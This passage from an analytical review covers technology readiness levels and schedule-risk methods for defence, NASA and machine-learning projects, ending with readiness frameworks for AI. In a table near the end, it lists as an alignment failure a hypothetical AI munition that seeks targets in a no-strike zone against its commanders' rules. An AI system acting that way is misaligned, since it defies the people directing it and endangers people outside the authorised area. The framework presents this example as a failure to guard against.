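That finding does not contradict GAO's, because a programme can assess its technology without that technology being mature. A team can carry out an excellent assessment, learn that its sensor is at level 4 and start the programme anyway. Officials may also be more likely to demand a formal assessment when a programme already looks risky, which would hide some of the benefit of assessments. But the result is evidence against the idea that the paperwork and discussion of an assessment are enough to keep a programme on time.

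### GAO's recent evidence

GAO's July 2026 review, described earlier, found that many programmes still enter the Pentagon's five-year route with immature technologies. It also found that nine programmes that had entered since 2018 with several immature technologies had made limited progress in maturing them. According to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026), many technologies were below level 6 and some below level 3. The programmes with immature technologies included a hypersonic cruise missile and an infrared sensor for satellites.

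Shelby Oakley, the GAO director responsible for the review, said programmes were using the route to mature technologies, although it was meant to produce a prototype or usable weapon within two to five years. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," she said, as quoted by Army Times.

This fits the view that immature technology causes delay, but it does not test how well levels predict delay, because GAO's summary gives no comparable results for the other 22 of the 40 programmes that entered the route. If those programmes were just as late, the levels would have had no predictive value. A technology at level 3 needs a lot of work before anyone can use it in combat, and a five-year limit leaves little time to do it. The evidence is therefore more convincing about very low levels than about the difference between level 6 and level 7.

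The widely reported figure of 12 years is GAO's average for the time that major programmes need to deliver a capability, although the Army Times headline presents it as a delay. GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed intermediate milestones without changing their delivery dates. If managers refuse to announce a new date, a programme can look punctual for years, so studies of slippage that use the latest official estimates will miss part of the delay.

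GAO wrote in 2026 that it had found in June 2025, as in 2024, that the Pentagon was struggling to carry out reforms meant to speed up delivery. That finding concerns the department's management more than readiness levels. Outside defence, GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) reported that the projects' cost and schedule performance was still improving, while the maturity of their technology had held steady. It also repeated that maturing technology early can help reduce overruns. But if performance improved while maturity stayed the same, something other than maturity probably contributed.

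### Delay is different from adoption

All these studies concern technologies already chosen for a programme. Many technologies are never chosen, even after they reach a respectable level. *Total Technology Readiness Level*, by Yu, Wahls and colleagues, most of them NASA and Boeing staff, describes three aircraft technologies that reached level 6 and then stalled.

The oldest is riblets, a textured surface that reduces air friction on an aircraft's skin. NASA flew a plastic film with riblets on a Learjet in 1986 and measured an 8 per cent reduction in drag. The test justified level 6, but airlines also needed to know how long the film would last and how to maintain it. Researchers were still testing versions of the idea more than thirty years later. In 2021 Lufthansa Technik and the chemical company BASF announced plans to fit a similar surface to Lufthansa Cargo's Boeing 777 freighters in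 2022.

NASA and Boeing tested the other two on a Boeing 757 in 2015. One was a set of coatings to keep insects off the wing, where their remains disturb the flow of air. Engineers flew them in Shreveport, Louisiana, which is known for its insects, and the coatings performed well in many respects. But they raised questions about installation and maintenance, and they changed the wing's colour, which mattered to airlines that want their aircraft to match. The other was active flow control, which blows jets of air over the tail so that a smaller tail can do the same job. It worked in flight, but the test aircraft needed an external heat exchanger, and engineers had not yet worked out how to manufacture the system or get it certified as safe.

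| Technology | What the flight test showed | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Riblets | Less drag | Wear, reliability and maintenance |
| Insect-repellent coatings | A cleaner wing surface | Installation, maintenance and appearance |
| Active flow control | Better airflow over the tail | Integration, manufacturing and certification |

The level 6 ratings were correct, since each technology had worked on a real aircraft in flight. No manufacturer had promised to deliver a product by a certain date, so the three cases did not produce the kind of delay that GAO and Dubos and colleagues measured. A level could therefore predict delay within programmes well but be a poor guide to whether a technology ever enters one.

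The decision to adopt a technology also depends on things that can change without any new test. Yu and colleagues mention regulation, finance, the market and the speed of the factory. In 2019, Boeing was building up to 60 of its 737s a month. A part that saved fuel but slowed the production line could cost the company more than it was worth, however well it had performed in flight.

Yu and colleagues conclude that reaching level 6 is essential but not sufficient for adoption. Their cases support the claim that it is not sufficient, since one technology that reached level 6 and then stalled is enough to establish this. The cases can't show how often technologies stall after reaching level 6, because the paper deliberately examines ones that met obstacles. To estimate the chance of adoption, researchers would have to follow every technology that reached level 6 in a given period, including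 those that manufacturers adopted without difficulty.

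## Alternatives that add difficulty, probability and time

A readiness level doesn't measure how much work remains, so some researchers have asked experts to grade the difficulty of that work. Others have used records of past programmes to estimate the probability of delay, or simulated a technology's progress month by month.

### Scores for the work that remains

*Research & Development Degree of Difficulty* (Mankins, 1998) proposed a second score to complement the readiness level, with five grades that each carry a probability that a normal research effort will succeed. Mankins later built these grades into his index for comparing designs.

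| Grade | Expected difficulty | What developers need | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Very low | One short line of development | 99% |
| II | Moderate | One approach, begun early enough to try another if it fails | 90% |
| III | High | Two approaches, begun early enough to change the subsystem | 80% |
| IV | Very high | Several approaches, begun early enough to change the whole system concept | 50% |
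| V | So high that success depends on a scientific breakthrough | Basic research before anyone can settle the design | 20% |

Two spacecraft batteries might both be at level 4 because they have worked on a laboratory bench. The first is a larger version of a cell the company has made for years. The second stores twice the energy, but its electrolyte breaks down after a few weeks and the chemists don't know why. Experts might put the first battery in grade II and the second in grade IV. The manager could improve the odds for the second by paying several teams to try different approaches. If each approach has an independent 50 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent with two approaches and 94 per cent with four. The second battery therefore needs four approaches to have better odds than the first has with one. But if all four use the same electrolyte, they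 may all fail for the same reason.

James Bilbro, a NASA technologist, later developed a more detailed score, the *advancement degree of difficulty*. Its nine levels run from 1, where the item already exists and needs little or no modification, to 9, where it lies so far outside anyone's experience that basic research must come first. Experts set the score by answering a questionnaire on design, manufacturing, testing and operation. Its questions include whether the necessary models, machines, test facilities and skilled people exist, and how hard it would be to get the missing ones. For the second battery, experts might find that the company has the right factory but no model of how the electrolyte ages, which a manager can act on more easily than a bare grade IV.

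Both scores rely on judgement, and people judge the chances of technical success differently. *Managerial Differences in Assessing Probabilities of Technical Success for R&D Projects*, an article in *Management Science*, traces these differences to personal, organisational and situational factors. A developer who overrates a technology's readiness may well underrate its difficulty too.

Mankins presented his percentages as part of the definitions and did not derive them from a count of past successes. Neither his score nor Bilbro's has a well-known test against outcomes, even one as limited as the studies linking readiness levels to delay. To test Mankins's grades, a researcher would have to record the grade at the start of many projects and later count how many succeeded. About seven projects in each grade would usually be enough to distinguish a 90 per cent chance of success from a 20 per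 cent chance, but distinguishing 90 per cent from 80 per cent would take about 200 in each. A modest study could therefore check whether success rates differ between the extreme grades, but the difference between grades II and III may never be properly tested.

### Reading a schedule margin from past delays

A 50 per cent chance of success is of limited use to a manager who has promised a launch in five years, because it has no date attached. Dubos and colleagues designed schedule-risk curves to show how much spare time a programme needs. They define schedule risk as the probability that a programme's slippage will exceed the margin its managers have added to the first estimate. If slippage at each starting level follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, then

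margin = *μ* + *zσ*,

where *μ* is the mean slippage at that level and *σ* is its standard deviation. The value of *z* depends on the risk the manager will accept. It is 0 for a risk of 50 per cent, 0.84 for 20 per cent and 1.64 for 5 per cent.

Suppose a programme starts at level 6 with an estimate of 60 months, and its manager will accept a one-in-five chance of running over. The curves fitted to the 28 NASA programmes give a mean slippage of 29 per cent and a maximum of 67 per cent. A quarter of that maximum, about 17 per cent, serves as the standard deviation. For a one-in-five risk, the margin is 29 + 0.84 × 17, or 43 per cent. The manager should therefore add 26 months and promise delivery of the spacecraft in 86 months.

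The same calculation gives the margins for other levels:

| Level at start | 50% risk | 20% risk | 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 132% | 174% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 6 | 29% | 43% | 56% |
| 7 | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| 8 | 9% | 14% | 18% |

A manager can also use the table to find the lowest readiness level that suits a fixed launch date. If the date allows a margin of only 25 per cent, a programme that can accept a 20 per cent risk should start at level 7 or above. Dubos and colleagues recommend a margin at least equal to the mean slippage, and want officials to see the curves instead of a single date. They warn that a longer schedule costs more, so some programmes won't be able to afford a low risk.

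The 5 per cent column is the least reliable. About six programmes at each level are too few to show how long a one-in-twenty delay is, so the figure depends on the bell curve. Dubos and colleagues assumed that curve because they had too few programmes to find the true shape. Estimating the standard deviation as a quarter of the range also probably understates it in samples this small. Correcting this raises the level 6 margins from 43 to a little over 50 per cent for a 20 per cent risk, and from 56 to about 73 per cent for a 5 per cent risk.

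Widespread use of the curves would also make them out of date. If planners start adding 43 per cent to every estimate, projects will overrun the new estimates by less, and anyone who still applies the old curves will allow for the same delay twice.

### Waiting for the slowest technology

A programme that depends on several technologies has to wait for the last of them. If five technologies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

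*Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, by Reeves, Kayat and Lim, describes a simulation of this problem for Constellation, NASA's former programme to return astronauts to the Moon. For each technology, the simulation draws a random time for every step up to level 6, based on similar past projects, and adds up the times. Full development of a lunar habitat or rover begins only when every technology it needs has reached level 6. Repeating the simulation many times gives the probability that each item will be in service by a given year.

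In Reeves and colleagues' example, the habitat has a 68 per cent chance of meeting its 2020 date and a 95 per cent chance of being in service by 2022. A pressurised supply module has a 38 per cent chance of meeting the same date and an 89 per cent chance of being in service by 2023. The simulation also shows which technologies are most likely to delay the module, so managers know where extra money would help most. The data are made up, so the example illustrates the kind of answer a manager would get but is no evidence that the answers are accurate.

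Dubos and Saleh, in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, apply a similar method to a single spacecraft. In the study behind the schedule-risk curves, each spacecraft had one average level. Here each instrument has its own starting level, from 4 to 9, and the simulation has three stages:

1. The computer draws a development time for each instrument and keeps the longest, because engineers can't finish the spacecraft until the last instrument arrives.
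2. It draws a time for integration and testing, which averages 4.8 months plus 4.5 months for each instrument.
3. It draws a time for shipping and launch preparation, which averages 4.7 months.

The simulation draws all these times from lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. These distributions never produce a negative time and have a long tail of very late results, so they suit development schedules better than an ordinary bell curve. Each instrument gets a single time from its starting level to delivery, and the simulation doesn't model the levels in between.

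| Number of instruments | Mean delivery time, all starting at level 4 | Mean delivery time, all starting at level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 78 months | 30 months |
| 6 | 111 months | 49 months |

Going from one instrument to six adds 47 months at level 4 and 25 months at level 9. Integration and testing accounts for about 22 of those months in both cases. The rest, about 25 months at level 4 but only two or three at level 9, is spent waiting for the slowest instrument. Development times vary more for immature instruments, so the slowest of six is likely to be much later than a typical one.

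The simulation also supports the earlier objection to averaging levels. A spacecraft with six instruments at level 6 takes 78 months on average. One with three at level 4, one at level 6 and two at level 9 has the same average level but takes 102 months. Dubos and Saleh describe the difference as a 31 per cent reduction, but the reduction from 102 to 78 months is 24 per cent.

They also report a 1 per cent chance of running more than six months over the mean for the uniform design and a 34 per cent chance for the mixed one. The 1 per cent must be a mistake, because Dubos's doctoral thesis, *Stochastic Modeling of Responsiveness, Schedule Risk and Obsolescence of Space Systems* (2011), gives figures for integration and testing that imply a standard deviation of 8.6 months. That variation alone would put the spacecraft more than six months late about a fifth of the time.

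Delivery times can also change which design is best. Dubos and Saleh count one unit of benefit for every month that each instrument works in orbit, within a period that begins when development starts. With instruments at level 4, a single-instrument spacecraft gives the most benefit over six years, because larger ones will usually still be on the ground. Over ten years, a spacecraft with four instruments gives the most. If the period begins at launch instead, as is traditional in spacecraft design, the larger spacecraft always gives more benefit, because the delay before launch is not counted.

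The evidence for the inputs is uneven. Dubos and Saleh had records of integration, testing and shipping for 21 NASA spacecraft, but none of comparable quality for single instruments. To justify the lognormal shape for instruments, they plotted the total schedules of the 28 programmes, each of which built a whole spacecraft. Their finding that mature instruments lead to earlier delivery follows from their assumption that those instruments take less time. The estimate of the extra wait for the slowest instrument is more informative, but it assumes that the instruments' delays are independent. If a budget cut slowed all six at once, they would tend to finish together and the extra wait would be shorter.

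### Maturation as a chain of yearly chances

Neither simulation lets a technology lose a level, although a failed test or a redesign can send one back. A Markov chain can include such setbacks. In this model, the chances of the next move depend only on the technology's current readiness level.

Consider a technology at level 5 that needs four steps to reach level 9, with a 0.5 chance of moving up each year. The average wait for each step is 1/0.5, or two years, so the average total is eight years. Now add a 0.1 chance each year of falling back one level, except from level 5, where the chain starts. Let *h*ₖ be the average time from reaching level *k* to first reaching the level above. One year passes whatever happens. With probability 0.4 the technology stays where it is, and with probability 0.1 it drops a level and has to regain it before trying again. So

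*h*ₖ = 1 + 0.4*h*ₖ + 0.1(*h*ₖ₋₁ + *h*ₖ), which gives *h*ₖ = 2 + 0.2*h*ₖ₋₁.

The first step still takes 2 years, and the next three take 2.4, 2.48 and about 2.5. The total is about 9.4 years, 17 per cent longer than before. The setbacks have a larger effect on the risk of missing a deadline:

| Deadline | Chance of reaching level 9 without setbacks | Chance with setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6% | 6% |
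| 8 years | 64% | 52% |
| 12 years | 93% | 81% |

With a 12-year deadline, the chance of failure rises from 7 to 19 per cent, and a manager who looked only at the average would miss most of that increase.

Dubos's thesis uses a chain of this kind for spacecraft. A spacecraft at level 4 has a 4.4 per cent chance of reaching level 5 in the next month. The monthly chance rises with each level, reaching 14.5 per cent for the move from level 9 to a further state for systems that have already flown. Dubos then adds a fixed 22.5 months for building, shipping and launch. The chain does not allow a spacecraft to fall back or skip a level.

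Dubos estimated the time from level 5 to level 6 as 17.4 months by subtracting the modelled average duration of programmes that started at level 6 (61.2 months) from that of programmes that started at level 5 (78.6 months). He had no records of spacecraft moving from level to level, so he was comparing different programmes, and those that started at level 5 may have been larger or more ambitious. The durations also came from a fitted curve, so each step is about 22 per cent shorter than the one before. The median times from the 1999 NASA interviews showed no such pattern.

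Dubos used the chain to examine a Pentagon argument for starting with immature technology, which is that mature technology may be obsolete by the time it reaches orbit. A second chain moved each spacecraft from state of the art to minor and then major obsolescence. In 10,000 simulated series of spacecraft, those designed to last five years were obsolete for about 72 per cent of their time in orbit, and their starting level made almost no difference. This counts against the Pentagon's argument less than it seems to, because he started the obsolescence clock at level 4 for every spacecraft, including those whose development began at a higher level.

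### Why constant chances are an assumption

A chain with fixed transition probabilities assumes that a technology's chance of moving up a level was the same in the 1990s as in the 2020s. It also assumes that a technology that has been at level 6 for five years is as likely to move up as one that has just reached it.

The second assumption can fail even if each technology's chance of advancing stays the same. Suppose half of the technologies at level 6 are easy, with a 0.8 chance of advancing each year, and half are hard, with a 0.2 chance. In the first year the average chance is 0.5. Most of the easy ones then leave, so only a fifth of the remainder are easy, and the average chance falls to 0.32 in the second year and 0.24 in the third. An analyst who sees only the levels would find that technologies become less likely to advance the longer they stay at level 6. Mankins's or Bilbro's score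 would help if it could separate the two groups at the start.

An analyst can relax the assumption by letting each level's chance vary with the calendar year, the time already spent at the level, or both. In the four-step chain without setbacks, for example, a budget cut after year four might halve the yearly chance to 0.25. By then the technology has made two of the four steps on average. The remaining two take an average of four years each, so the average total rises from 8 years to 12. The chance of reaching level 9 within eight years falls from 64 to 34 per cent.

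The more flexible chain also needs far more information. With fixed chances, four steps require four numbers, or seven with setbacks. If each of those seven chances can differ in each of twelve years, the analyst needs 84 numbers. A dozen technologies provide too little data to estimate that many, so the analyst has to assume a simple pattern, such as a chance that falls by the same proportion each year. This still assumes that the future will resemble the past in some way, but it is a weaker assumption than fixed chances.

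### Simulating the team and its tasks

A Markov chain doesn't explain why a technology has a 0.5 chance of advancing. In *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (October 2025), Pessoa, Naess and colleagues try to derive a technology's progress from the work done on it, with oil and gas research in mind.

Their model has two layers. The first is agent-based, meaning that simulated individuals follow simple rules. Team members pick up tasks, get faster with experience and send finished work to an internal review and then to the client, after which some tasks need rework. The second layer uses system dynamics, a method that tracks total quantities and the rates at which they change. It follows how much work is waiting, under review or approved. The model also calculates schedule pressure:

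pressure = remaining effort / (remaining time × team members).

Moderate pressure speeds the team up, but heavy pressure slows it down. Each simulated week, progress on the tasks changes the totals, and the resulting pressure changes how fast people work.

The test project has 15 tasks and a deadline of 156 weeks. Early tasks, such as feasibility studies, need the most effort and have up to a 50 per cent chance of rework, compared with 10 to 18 per cent for the last tasks, integration and commercialisation. Pessoa and colleagues use the share of finished tasks as a stand-in for maturity, and run the model 100 times to estimate the probability that the project has matured by a given week. If the team can work on tasks in parallel, that probability reaches 90 per cent by about week 70. If each task has to wait for the one before, reaching 90 per cent takes more than 200 weeks, although time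 spent in rework falls by 88 per cent.

This is not quite a probability of reaching each readiness level. Every task counts equally, so four finished tasks out of 15 give the same maturity whether they are feasibility studies or preparations for sale. In the parallel version, the team can finish a commercialisation task before anyone has shown that the idea works, which an assessor would not accept as progress towards level 9.

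The published durations don't agree either. For the five-person team, the text gives 72 weeks in parallel and 171 in sequence, while the table of results gives 88 and 208. In a second experiment, the same team working in sequence takes 264 weeks. Random variation between runs might explain the gaps, but in that case a manager can learn very little from a single run. Also in the second experiment, teams of three, seven and ten people never finished the sequential project, even in 600 weeks. Pessoa and colleagues attribute this to a rule that makes each person keep a task until its reviews are over. Nobody is then free to start the next task, whereas a real manager would reassign somebody.

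Pessoa and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and did not test it on real projects. They chose the inputs themselves, partly because companies keep detailed project data private. They count the model's agreement with known patterns, such as more rework when tasks overlap, as a form of validation, but a model with rework and review delays in its rules will tend to produce such patterns even if its numbers are unrealistic. They also concede that five people would be unlikely to take a complex offshore technology from early research to the market in 156 weeks, so the simulated team probably works too fast.

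### Forecasting cost directly

Some forecasters leave maturity out altogether and predict a product's cost or performance from its own history. The best-known method is the experience curve, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936. It relates the cost of a unit to *n*, the total number of units ever made:

cost = *c*₁ × *n*^(−*b*),

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. Every doubling of *n* multiplies the cost by the same factor, 2^(−*b*). If the factor is 0.8, a battery that costs $100 today will cost $80 when total production has doubled and about $51 when it has doubled three times. A rival method, a general form of Moore's law, assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however many units factories make.

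Researchers have tested these methods much more thoroughly than any of the maturity models. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at some past date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Wright's formula gave the best forecasts. Moore's law came close behind, largely because production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Errors grew with the length of the forecast.

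Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared such formulas with experts' forecasts in a 2021 study of six energy technologies. The formulas did better overall when checked against actual costs in 2019. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But nearly all forecasts of both kinds were too pessimistic, probably because policies and markets had changed the energy sector, so even the best-tested method depends on past trends continuing.

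The result is a reason for caution about difficulty scores, which depend on the same kind of expert judgement, but it doesn't mean a manager could replace them with an experience curve. Fitting the curve requires years of cost and production figures, and a battery at level 4 has no sales and perhaps a few dozen hand-made cells. Experience curves are most useful for products already on the market, where readiness levels have little left to measure. They also forecast a product's cost if production continues, not whether an unproven technology will work.

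### The data these methods need

Every method in this section except the difficulty scores needs records that few organisations keep. Reeves and colleagues say that project documents, journals and news reports rarely record when a technology reached each level, so analysts have to infer the dates from vague or conflicting accounts. They would also like to know whether each project had enough money, whether a particular vehicle needed the technology, and whether that vehicle could have flown without it. A project that spent six years waiting for funds is a poor guide to how long a fully funded one will take. Dubos and colleagues found much less data on readiness than on cost.

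The amount of data required is larger than it may seem. To estimate a yearly chance of about 0.5 to within 0.1 either way, with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

technology-years at that level, for example 48 technologies that each spent two years there. Four levels would require nearly 400. The NASA interviews of 1999 supply a few dozen for most steps. NASA's newer project database shows that a large agency can collect enough, at least for the lower levels. A company with five projects can't, and would have to borrow figures from elsewhere.

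The lack of data is a serious problem for anyone who has to choose between a margin of 43 per cent and one of 51, but it matters less when every plausible input leads to the same decision. In the four-step chain, the average time to level 9 is 8 years without setbacks and about 11 if the yearly chance of falling back is 0.2. A manager who has promised the technology in six years doesn't need to know the true chance of falling back, because even without setbacks the chance of success is only about one in three. To defend the promise, the manager would have to argue that the yearly chance of advancing is well above 0.5, a claim that colleagues can at least dispute.

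Organisations that already assess readiness at every decision gate could collect much of the missing data cheaply. They would have to record the date of each change of level, the money spent between changes and the reason for any setback, including for projects they cancelled.

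## Readiness scales for machine learning and AI

Records of past projects are most useful when a technology changes little after assessors rate it, but artificial intelligence (AI) often changes. Engineers train a machine learning model on example data, and they can rely on it only while the data it receives in service resemble those examples. One model can also have many uses, such as drafting letters, translating contracts and writing software, and developers often replace a model within months. If a company used one model for 50 jobs and received three new versions a year, an assessor who rated every version for each job would have to produce 150 ratings a year.

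*Data drift* is a change in the data a model receives after its release. Write *p*ₜ(*c*) for the share of inputs that come from condition *c* at time *t*, and *e*(*c*) for the model's error rate in that condition. The overall error rate is then

error(*t*) = sum over *c* of *p*ₜ(*c*) × *e*(*c*).

Freezing the model fixes *e* but not *p*. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a NASA project that watches the night sky with hundreds of cameras and uses a model to tell meteors from planes, birds and clouds. Smoke changes the view, and at stations in Australia and New Zealand the model mistook fireflies for meteors. Suppose the model gets 1 per cent of images wrong on clear nights and 20 per cent on smoky ones. If 5 per cent of the images are smoky, the overall error rate is about 2 per cent. In a bad fire season, with 40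 per cent smoky images, the same model has an error rate of 8.6 per cent. A rating that records the highest demonstration so far would not reflect the increase.

### Ten levels with planned returns

In *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, Lavin and Renard (2020) proposed a version of the scale for machine learning, starting at level 0. They considered NASA's process excessive for most software but wanted to keep its formal reviews. Lavin and a larger group from NASA, universities and companies expanded the new scale the next year.

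| Level | What the team does | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works out an idea and its mathematics | Often none |
| 1 | Runs small experiments on the model's properties | A sample, real or synthetic |
| 2 | Tests the principle in a simulated setting and writes formal requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data |
| 3 | Improves the code so that others can use and test it | Much the same, with some set aside for tests |
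| 4 | Shows that the model is useful in a real application | Real, representative data |
| 5 | Hands the model to a product team as part of a larger application | Much the same, shared with more engineers |
| 6 | Brings the code up to product standard | Data from new sources, including deliberately misleading examples |
| 7 | Connects the model to existing systems | A fixed "golden" set for comparing versions |
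| 8 | Tests the finished system under expected conditions | Live data, often while the model runs in the background |
| 9 | Runs, monitors and updates the system | Live data, with checks for drift |

Each level ends with a gated review, in which a panel either passes the technology or lists the work it still needs. The head of the research team reviews level 0 alone, and the rest of the team joins at level 1. Engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product. Lavin and colleagues want level 5 to be hard to pass, because the organisation commits money to a product after that review. They also want reviews to continue at regular intervals after level 9, whereas an ordinary technology has no more reviews to pass once it reaches that level.

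The team starts a record card at level 0 and updates it at every level. The card names the people responsible and the versions of the code, model and data, and it lists assumptions, known weaknesses and intended uses. One example card, for a level 4 program that helps experts examine brain tissue, reports an accuracy above 97 per cent on the five main brain cancers. It also records the assumption that all images come from exactly the same sensors as the training images. A hospital that bought a new scanner would know from the card that the accuracy figure might no longer apply.

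The team also scores the risk of each requirement by multiplying the probability of failure by a value from 1 to 10. A 90 per cent chance of failing a requirement valued at 1 therefore scores the same as a 10 per cent chance of failing one valued at 9. This makes sense only if the second requirement matters nine times as much, which is a stronger assumption than equal spacing between the values.

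### A switchback from level 9 to level 4

A *switchback* deliberately returns a component to an earlier level, and the component must then pass each level's requirements and reviews again. Sometimes this happens because engineers discover a technical gap, such as a proof of concept at level 4 that turns out to need more research at level 2. A review panel can also order a switchback, often because money or priorities have changed. Lavin and colleagues also build some switchbacks into the process, so that any change to a system in service sends the changed component back to level 7 or earlier. In the 2020 version, feedback from users of a program that positions solar panels led to new features at level 6 and new research at level 3.

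Lavin and colleagues used a switchback from level 9 to level 4 for a program that finds defects in metal surfaces. They found that the balance between false alarms and missed defects changed from one site to another. An example with invented numbers shows why adjusting a setting might not be enough. Suppose the program scores every part and flags any that score above 2. At the first factory, sound parts average 0 and defective parts average 4, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. At the second factory, brighter lamps raise the scores of sound parts by 1 but don't change the scores of defective parts.

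| Factory and threshold | Sound parts flagged | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| First factory, flags above 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Second factory, flags above 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Second factory, flags above 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but lets through about seven times as many defects. The team therefore starts a new version at level 4, with photographs from the second factory. At level 5 it gives the product team a card that specifies the lighting. At level 6 it tests the code under other kinds of lamps, and at level 7 it checks that the new version still works on the golden set from the first factory. At level 8 the model scores live parts at the second factory while human inspectors make the decisions. The old version stays in service at the first factory, at level 9.

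The new version has to pass five reviews to return to level 9. If the company releases a version every three months, the team would face a review every two and a half weeks and be under pressure to treat some as a formality.

Switchbacks remove half of the fixed-order assumption. In El-Khoury and Kenley's terms, progress no longer has to be monotonic, but the scale is still meant to be complete, because a technology can't skip levels once it has entered. It can enter partway up, though the two versions differ on where. Lavin and Renard started an off-the-shelf object recognition model at level 4, while the 2021 version starts one at level 3. The monitoring and the cards also help with stationarity, since a team can use them to see when old evidence no longer applies.

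The evidence that the levels improve results comes from the developers' own projects. The meteor project discovered ten new meteor showers and its camera network grew sixfold, but automation and extra cameras, rather than the levels, could explain that success. Lavin and colleagues often say what would have gone wrong without the levels, but they do not compare their projects with similar ones that did not use them.

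### Rating readiness together with generality

Switchbacks are less help with a technology that works well in narrow uses and badly in broad ones. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the European Commission, address this by giving a technology several ratings. They define a series of versions, each normally covering everything the previous one does and more, and assign an ordinary readiness level to each. A robot that vacuums floors is at level 9, for example, but one that also tidied objects and cleaned walls while people and pets moved around would rate lower. Their ratings for facial recognition show the same pattern:

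| What the system has to handle | Level in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Still, front-facing people in good light | 9 |
| Less cooperative people, with controlled cameras and light, as at an airport | 7 to 9 |
| Any person, camera, angle or light | 1 to 3 |

Each rating refers to the best company or research team in the world, on the grounds that others quickly copy digital technology. A panel of specialists checked the ratings, and the study gives a range of levels where the evidence or the experts left a rating uncertain.

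This solves a problem, because facial recognition is at level 9 for passport photographs but was not at that level for a crowd filmed at dusk. It also makes the intended use part of the rating, much as NASA does when it rates a landing system separately for Mars and the Moon.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recognise that readiness and generality are both ordinal, but they also interpret the slope of a chart that plots one against the other. They suggest that a steep drop may call for fundamental research and that technologies with flatter curves look more promising. A slope depends on the distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. If the study had inserted two more versions between the airport and the crowd, the same technology would have had a gentler slope.

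### Three ratings from 2020, six years later

Three of the study's lowest ratings went to the most general versions of translation, expert systems and learning by demonstration.

| Technology | Level in 2020 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, high-quality translation of any text | 1 | Language models translate almost any kind of text, in everyday use |
| Expert system with broad knowledge and common sense | 1 | General assistants answer questions in most fields, for a very large public |
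| Learning a task in any field from a few demonstrations | 2 | Models pick up many new tasks from a few examples, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more |

All three technologies are well past levels 1 and 2, where nobody has yet built anything that works. An assessor could still refuse to put any of them at level 9, because literary translators might dispute that the translations are "high-quality", assistants make mistakes that few people would, and the 2020 definition of learning by demonstration requires reliable results in any field.

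The ratings may have been fair descriptions of the technologies in 2020, but the forecasts that went with them were wrong. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called unrestricted high-quality translation a utopia in the short or medium term, and did not expect general learning by demonstration to reach level 9 soon. Forecasts based on NASA's past transition times would have been no better. In the 1999 interviews, technologies that reached level 9 had taken an average of 16.3 years to get there from level 1, which would put the first two at level 9 in about 2037.

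Past times were a poor guide partly because large language models, a single general technology, improved all three technologies at once. The study's 2020 list of twelve technologies did not include language generation. *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) rated the original technologies again and added language generation and audio-visual content generation. Regular revision keeps the ratings current, but it can't correct forecasts already made from the old ones.

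These three cases show that a technology rated at a low level can then progress very fast, but not how often this happens. They are also among the technologies that language models helped most. To test whether the 2020 ratings had any predictive value, a researcher would have to track every rated technology, including robots and cars.

### Minimum thresholds for military AI

A system can be general and widely used without being safe to rely on in combat. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) therefore proposes an AI Readiness Level for national security. According to *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the defence experts whom Browne, Pike and Bailey interviewed judged the ordinary scale ineffective for measuring AI. Under the framework, a system can advance only if it meets a minimum standard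 in five areas, which *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) explains in more detail.

| Area | What assessors ask | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Does the system keep to its commanders' goals and rules? | A munition looks for targets in a no-strike zone |
| Justified confidence | Do tests in varied conditions give good reason to trust it? | A target-recognition model works in clear weather but not in fog |
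| Governance | Is someone responsible for monitoring, updating and stopping it? | Nobody notices when its performance declines |
| Human readiness | Can its users judge when to rely on it? | Staff accept every recommendation, or ignore them all |
| Data readiness | Do the training and test data cover the intended conditions? | A drone trained on summer images has to fly in winter |

The drone might reach level 7 on the ordinary scale after a successful summer flight, because that scale has no separate requirement for data. The new framework would hold it back until the team had collected winter images and tested the model on them.

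As with the weakest-link method, good user training can't make up for bad data. The areas overlap because justified confidence also covers how well people and the system work together, so one weakness can cause a system to fail two tests. The governance requirement also addresses stationarity, because Browne and Bailey expect a model's performance to change after release and want new failures to trigger a reassessment.

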